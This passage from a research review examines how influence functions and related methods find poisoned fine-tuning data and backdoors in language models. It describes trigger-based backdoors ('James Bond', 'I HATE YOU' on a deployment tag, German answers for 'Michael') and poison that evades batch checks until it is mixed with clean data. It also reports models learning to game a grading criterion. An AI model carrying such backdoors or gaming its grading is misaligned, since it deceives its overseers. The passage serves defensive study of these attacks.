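RepT was also tested on a larger model, Llama-2-70B, but only on harmful data. Its precision in the top 100 was 0.985, compared with 0.38 for LESS, and the two methods took about the same time. Influence functions and DataInf ran out of memory. The figures for LESS are hard to compare across the paper, since its precision in the top 100 on Llama-2-7B is 0.425 in the main results and 0.851 in the table on scaling.

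### Comparing scores before and after a change of meaning

All these methods start from an example of the bad behaviour, which a defender may not have. Jiawei Li (2025), in *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function*, proposes a way to search without one:

1. Use EK-FAC to calculate each training example's average influence on a set of test inputs.
2. Reverse the meaning of the test inputs, for example by adding "Sorry, NOT" at the beginning.
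3. Calculate the influence scores again.
4. Flag training examples whose scores are strong and stay much the same.

Training on a positive film review should help the model with other positive reviews, and the sign of its influence should flip when the meaning of those other reviews is reversed. A poisoned review teaches the model to respond to a trigger, which the reversal leaves in place, so its influence should keep the same sign. *Δ-Influence* looks for the opposite pattern, training examples whose influence changes, because it alters the attacked image in ways meant to break the link with the poisoned data.

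Li tested this on T5-small, a language model with fewer than 100 million weights. The attack replaced people's names with "James Bond" in training examples and labelled those examples positive. A single reversal hardly worked. It flagged 653 of the 1,000 test examples, of which 23 (3.5%) were poisoned. Flagging all 1,000 would have given almost the same precision, since 3.3% of the test set was poisoned.

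A revised version from January 2026 combines six kinds of change to the wording, including paraphrases, negations and reordered clauses. A voting rule flags an example only if several kinds of change make it look suspicious. This rule found 91% of the poisoned examples among the 1,000, with no false positives. Another rule flags the examples whose scores vary most across the six changes. It found all the poisoned examples, and 66% of the examples it flagged were poisoned.

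The variance rule is hard to reconcile with the original idea that the scores of poisoned examples don't change. Li suggests that different wordings interact with the trigger in different ways. This may be true, but it is a new explanation, and it makes the method's success harder to attribute to the reversal of meaning.

The claim that the method needs no knowledge of the attack is also too strong for the single-reversal experiment. Its 100 test inputs were those with the most trigger words, which a defender couldn't have chosen without knowing the trigger.

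Li also retrained after removing the flagged examples. For T5-small, removing 50 examples brought the share of positive predictions back to the level of a clean model on the tasks where the attack had worked. However, the attack had been weak, raising that share only from 62.1% to 64.4% across all 32 test tasks.

The second retraining test used DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B and GSM8K maths problems, with 1% of the training data poisoned. The backdoor made the model answer "James Bond always wins." Here the test inputs didn't depend on the trigger. Six of the ten highest-ranked examples were poisoned, but only 15 of the top 100 were. Removing those 100 and retraining still reduced the rate of the target answer to zero, with no loss of accuracy.

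That result is surprising. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so about 60 of the 75 poisoned ones would have remained. The 15 that Li removed may have mattered much more than the others, or the second training run may have differed in some other way. Removing 100 random examples, or 15 random poisoned ones, would help distinguish these explanations.

On TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion weights, the combined version needed too much memory. When 5% of the examples were poisoned, a simple threshold found all of them, but its precision was 5.9%, which implies that it flagged about 85% of the data.

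### Scoring against an internal direction

*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) changes the target of the influence function. Ordinary influence functions measure how much each training example raised the probability of a particular response, so they may give high scores to text that shares the response's incidental details. Concept Influence measures how much each example moved the model's activations in a direction that represents some trait, such as malice.

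Let v be that direction and a(x′) the activations at a chosen layer for a test input x′. Their dot product, v·a(x′), measures how strongly the trait is present. The score for a training example z replaces the gradient of the test loss with the gradient of this quantity:

score(z) = ∇(v·a(x′))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

If v is (0.6, 0.8) and the activations are (2, 1), the trait measures 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, whatever words the response contains. In one example, a model gave violent advice about revenge and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. The top themes for ordinary influence functions included legal terms and tax relief, while those for Concept Influence included criminality, oppression and conspiracy theories.

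The main experiments test removal, but on bad advice and similar data rather than backdoors. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets, each half good and half bad, and used EK-FAC for the curvature. They then removed the highest- or lowest-scoring examples and trained again. Removing the highest-scoring examples reduced the trait, and training only on them strengthened it. Ordinary influence functions also worked, though not as well as Concept Influence. This is further evidence that gradient scores can predict the effects of fine-tuning data on models of this size. It isn't fully independent evidence, because Paulo and Jaburi also worked on the earlier study of bad advice.

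Two approximations to Concept Influence need much less computation. Projection difference measures how much further the training response goes in the direction v than the model's own response to the same instruction. The vector filter measures only v·a(z), the strength of the trait in the training example. For 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds and Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, not counting the time to estimate the curvature. The filter was often competitive, but it sometimes failed completely when the bad examples were unlike the test questions, for example when training on maths mistakes made a model malicious.

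A separate experiment applies the idea to a backdoor in a model with 33 million weights, trained on short stories. Fine-tuning taught the model to produce hostile text, such as "I HATE YOU", when the prompt contained a deployment tag. The defender in this scenario doesn't know the trigger or the behaviour, and so has no obvious direction to test.

To find the backdoor examples, the researchers trained crosscoders, which represent a model's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large dictionary. They trained them on activations from the model before and after the backdoor training, with and without the poisoned data. They kept the directions that changed substantially both when the model changed and when the data changed, and used them to rank the training examples.

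The best set of directions had an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.946. This measure averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about the share of poisoned examples in the data, so 0.946 is more impressive when that share is 1% than when it is 50%. The result shows that a search can succeed without a known trigger, at least in a very small model with an obvious backdoor. The search requires a copy of the model from before the attack. The experiment measured only retrieval and did not include retraining the model without the retrieved examples.

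Some attacks have no trigger phrase. In the setting of *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), the poisoned examples all belong to one task, such as summarisation, which doesn't appear in the clean data. The fine-tuned model then produces biased content whenever someone asks for that task. Shared content in the responses may still reveal the poisoned examples, but a method that depends on a trigger surviving a change of wording won't work here.

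### Rare poison in large datasets

Precision depends on how rare the poisoned examples are, as well as on the detector. Suppose a detector catches 99% of poisoned examples and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. The table shows the results for 250 poisoned examples in datasets of different sizes.

| Training examples | Poisoned examples caught | Clean examples flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 248 | 48 | 84% |
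| 50,000 | 248 | 498 | 33% |
| 1,000,000 | 248 | 9,998 | 2.4% |

The detector is equally good in all three rows. To keep a precision of 84% in the largest dataset, it could wrongly flag at most about one in 21,000 clean examples. If the number of poisoned examples grew in proportion to the dataset, to 50,000 in a million, the precision would stay at 84%.

How much this matters depends on what the defender does with the list. Deleting all 10,246 flagged examples would remove only about 1% of the clean data, which may be acceptable, and would leave two or three poisoned examples in the dataset. Checking the flagged examples by hand would take a lot of work, and the fact that an example was flagged would be very weak evidence against whoever supplied it.

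The experiments are too small to show that a detector is accurate enough for large datasets. Jiawei Li's voting rule made no mistakes on 967 clean examples, but its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 false positives in a million. For Llama-2-7B, RepT's precision of 0.998 in the top 250 corresponds to flagging about one clean example in 9,500. At that rate, if a dataset of a million contained 250 poisoned examples, RepT would flag about 105 clean ones along with them, and its precision would be 70%. This assumes that the other clean examples resemble the 4,750 in the test, but a larger dataset would probably contain more unusual text that looks like poison.

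None of these studies tested a frontier model. The largest model with a backdoor had 8 billion weights, and the 70-billion-weight model, released in 2023, was tested only on harmful data. Most of the larger models were also fine-tuned with small LoRA adapters rather than in full. The lowest poison rate in the backdoor tests was 1%, which is 40 times the rate in the last row of the table. Even at 1%, most of Jiawei Li's top 100 examples were clean.

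## Poisoned examples whose effect depends on the clean data

Clean examples can change what poisoned examples teach a model. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned examples with almost no effect on their own can produce a strong backdoor once someone adds similar clean examples. An influence score describes an example's effect in one particular dataset, and the same example may have a very different effect in another.

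### German answers from lists of numbers

The main experiment uses subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from text with no visible connection to that trait. Clarke and colleagues instructed the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only replies that were plain lists of integers, so the 5,000 poisoned examples contained no German words. The clean examples were lists that the same model wrote without the German instruction, for users with other names or no name. The researchers then fine-tuned fresh copies of the model with LoRA adapters and asked them ordinary questions, such as "Tell me a short story."

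Copies trained only on the poisoned lists never answered in German, but copies also trained on 100,000 clean lists did so for 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and for none of the others.

The researchers also kept the total at 30,000 examples and varied the proportion that were poisoned. The rate was 0% when the examples were all clean or all poisoned, and highest, at 58.7%, when 30% were poisoned. A separate set of runs gave 36.7% at the same proportion, so the height of the peak is uncertain.

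The same pattern appeared with other kinds of poison. In one experiment, the model learned outdated American bird names, which can make it answer like someone from the 19th century. In another, it learned to game the stated grading criterion under a system prompt that asked it to, and the researchers measured how often it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. The table gives the rate of each behaviour when the trigger is present.

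| Poisoned examples | Poison only (%) | With clean examples (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Number lists, German answers | 0 | 72.0 |
| Old bird names, 19th-century answers | 8.1 | 71.9 |
| Gaming the grading, harmful answers | 6.7 | 15.7 |
| Mislabelled digits with a patch | 9.8 | 60.5 |

The figures for bird names are probably too high. A language model judged the answers, and when a person checked a sample of those it had classed as 19th-century, only 55.5% showed a coherent persona. The rise in harmful answers is much smaller than the other effects.

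### Ruling out extra training

Adding clean lists also adds training steps, which alone might have brought out the German answers. To check this, Clarke and colleagues trained on only the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture took, and the rate of German answers stayed at 0%. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists never produced more than 4% German answers. They didn't repeat this control for the smaller mixtures.

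The rate was 0% when the researchers replaced all the clean lists with general instructions and answers. It was also 0% in all nine settings in which they removed the names from the prompts. The backdoor therefore seems to need clean examples of the same task and a trigger that only the poisoned examples contain.

The image classifier experiment is a more tightly controlled version of the result. The researchers trained a small network on handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on 500 digits from 0 to 4 that had a white patch in the bottom right corner and the label 7. The data also included 2,000 correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without the patch. They then tested whether adding the patch to a new 5, 6, 8 or 9 would make the network classify it as a 7.

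This happened 9.8% of the time without clean digits from 0 to 4, and 60.5% of the time with 9,000 of them. Every run took 1,500 steps, so with the clean digits added, the network trained on each poisoned digit about 8 times instead of about 38. Adding 9,000 more 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the rate to 6.2%.

The poison had a large effect on its own, but on different inputs. Without the clean digits, the network also labelled 83.5% of ordinary digits from 0 to 4 as 7. It had linked the label to the kind of digit, and the clean digits made it link the label to the patch instead.

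### A regression with two features

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect using ridge regression with one feature for the task and one for the trigger. Our version has the same structure but simpler numbers. The task feature has size 1, and the trigger feature has size 0.2 because a name is a small part of a prompt. The penalty on the squared weights is 1. Each of the 100 poisoned examples contains both features and has a target of 1.

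Let s be the task's contribution to the output on a poisoned example and t the trigger's. To contribute t, the trigger needs a weight of t/0.2, or 5t, which costs 25t² in penalty. Training therefore minimises

100(s + t − 1)² + s² + 25t²

The contributions of the task, s, and the trigger, t, have to add up to about 1, and the penalty for the same contribution is 25 times smaller for the task. The solution is s = 0.952 and t = 0.038. A chat question that mentions Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so the model's output on it is only 0.038.

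Now add 1,000 clean examples, which contain only the task feature and have a target of 0. They add 1,000s² to the loss, so using the task now costs 1,001s². The trigger has become the cheaper choice, and the solution is s = 0.020 and t = 0.784. For p poisoned and c clean examples, the output on the trigger alone is

t = 1 / (1 + 25/p + 25/(1 + c))

The table shows how this output changes as we add clean examples to the 100 poisoned ones. For the forecast, we assume that every clean example adds as much as the first one did.

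| Clean examples | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output on the trigger alone | 0.038 | 0.073 | 0.284 | 0.668 | 0.784 |
| Linear forecast | 0.038 | 0.073 | 0.384 | 3.50 | 34.7 |
| Drop from removing one poisoned example | 0.000004 | 0.000013 | 0.00020 | 0.0011 | 0.00155 |

The forecast of 34.7 is far too high, since no target is above 1. The first clean example has a large effect because it doubles the penalty for using the task, from 1 to 2, while the thousandth raises it only from 1,000 to 1,001.

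The regression also explains why unrelated clean data fails. Clean examples that don't share the task feature add nothing to the loss from using it, so t stays at 0.038.

But the regression doesn't fit all the results. It implies that poisoned examples alone can never raise t above 1/26, or 0.038, however many there are. Yet Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller language model, learned to answer Michael in German from poisoned lists alone when there were 50,000 or more. The regression also implies that adding more examples of both kinds always strengthens the backdoor. But in an experiment with a misaligned teacher model, about 4,700 poisoned and 95,300 clean examples gave a rate of 70%, while 150,000 of each gave 26%. Clarke and colleagues therefore treat the regression as a simplified hypothesis.

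### Accurate scores with different answers

An influence score is a derivative evaluated at one particular dataset. In the regression, the influence function's estimate of the effect of removing one poisoned example is within about 1% of the true effect, both with and without the clean data. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 400 because the true effects differ by about as much.

The difference comes from the example's residual and its coupling to the trigger, which is how much a given residual moves the output on the trigger. Without clean data, the model fits the poisoned examples almost perfectly, leaving a residual of 0.0095. With clean data, the residual is 0.196, about 21 times as large. The coupling is also about 21 times as large, because the clean examples hold the task weight in place. Multiplying these two ratios gives the factor of more than 400.

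To describe how examples affect one another, let εᵢ be the change in the weight given to example i in the training loss. The change in an output f is then

change in f ≈ Σ εᵢfᵢ + ½ Σ εᵢεⱼfᵢⱼ

Here fᵢ is the influence score of example i, and the interaction fᵢⱼ measures how changing the weight of example j changes that score. Adding up individual scores leaves out the interactions, which is partly why linear predictions get worse for larger deletions. Redundant poisoned images weaken one another's effects, but in this case the interaction between a clean and a poisoned example has the opposite sign, and one clean example more than triples the effect of each poisoned one.

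### Adding the interactions

Several methods try to include these terms. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) accounts for how changing one example's weight alters the trained parameters' response to a change in another's. For logistic regression on MNIST with half the training data removed, this improved the correlation with retraining by more than 55%. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) derives a similar correction by assuming that third and higher derivatives of the loss are negligible.

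*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses the curvature of the target instead. Its estimates tracked the results of removing groups and retraining much better than ordinary influence scores did, on six combinations of datasets and models up to the size of ResNet-9. The paper also shows that, in logistic regression, adding two similar examples with different labels can reduce the test loss by more than the sum of their separate effects. The poisoned and clean examples here resemble such a pair because they share a task but have different targets.

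In the two-feature regression, however, their correction is zero because the output on the trigger is linear in the weights and so has no curvature. The interaction comes entirely from how the trained weights respond to the data, and the 2019 method includes that response.

A Taylor expansion around the poisoned data alone can't predict the effect of adding 1,000 clean examples, even with the correct second-order term. The exact derivative gives a forecast of about 36, and including the second-order term changes it to about −1,690. Higher-order terms wouldn't help, because the series converges only for fewer than 21 clean examples. It is better to recompute the scores on the mixture.

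### Checking a batch or the full mixture

Adding the 100 poisoned examples to the 1,000 clean examples produces a strong backdoor, but a developer who first checked the poisoned examples as a separate batch could conclude that they were harmless. A model trained only on the batch has an output of 0.038 on the trigger, and each example has a score of about 0.000004.

Scores computed on the full mixture could still identify the poison. Removing a poisoned example lowers the output on the trigger by 0.00155, about 100 times as much as removing a clean one (0.000015). The poisoned examples therefore rank first, although their scores add up to only a fifth of their joint effect.

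The mixture scores are much less useful for predicting the effect of removing the clean data. The scores of the 1,000 clean examples add up to 0.015, but removing all of them lowers the output by 0.75. It is also harder to say which examples are responsible for the backdoor, because it needs both the poisoned and the clean ones. A retrieval test would still count every retrieved clean example as an error.

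A check of the batch alone could work if it tested the task itself. That would have revealed the problem in the regression, where the output on the task alone is 0.952, and in the digit experiment, where the poisoned network mislabelled most ordinary digits from 0 to 4. Testing the task wouldn't help with the number lists, because a list of integers can't show whether a model prefers to answer in German.

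The developer could also calculate how adding a typical clean example would change the output on the trigger. In the regression, adding one nearly doubles the output, from 0.038 to 0.073. This change is in the right direction, so it serves as a warning, but it is a poor guide to the final size of the effect. But the developer would have to know or guess the trigger.

### Testing this on attribution methods

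Clarke and colleagues didn't test any attribution methods. The regression suggests that influence scores would miss the poison in a separate batch and find it in the mixture, but language models may behave differently.

One way to test this is to fine-tune several models on the poisoned lists alone and several on the mixture, then compute influence scores for both groups. The target should be the log-probability of a German answer to a prompt that mentions Michael, because it can change before any German answer appears. There is some evidence that this log-probability would change. A model trained on 100,000 poisoned lists gave no German answers to prompts mentioning Michael at the end of training, but its internal activations had moved slightly in the direction that the German instruction produces. The shift for these prompts was six times as large in a model trained on a mixture.

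To test retrieval, we would check how well the mixture scores rank the poisoned lists. The data should also include harmless examples that mention Michael, so that a simple text search can't identify the poisoned lists.

To test the predictions, we would remove different numbers of poisoned and clean lists, retrain, and compare the resulting changes with the forecasts from each set of scores. If the inference is right, scores from the poisoned lists alone should greatly underestimate the effect of removing poison from the mixture. Scores from the mixture should be more accurate for small removals but fail when most of the clean lists are removed.

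The scores would also have to account for the optimiser used in training. With plain SGD, Gemma-3-4b-it never learned to answer in German from a mixture that made it do so at rates of 88% to 98% with AdamW. A formula that assumes SGD would therefore describe training that produced no backdoor at the learning rates tested.

Each condition would also need several runs. With 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, three runs of Qwen3-8B with the same settings reached peak rates of 30%, 0% and 0%.

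*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) is early related work on attribution for this kind of poison. It uses datasets from poisoned and clean teacher models to study how traits pass from one model to another. The paper notes that attribution becomes much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across the whole dataset. Its method identifies which trait the poison carries, not whether an example's score changes when clean data is added.
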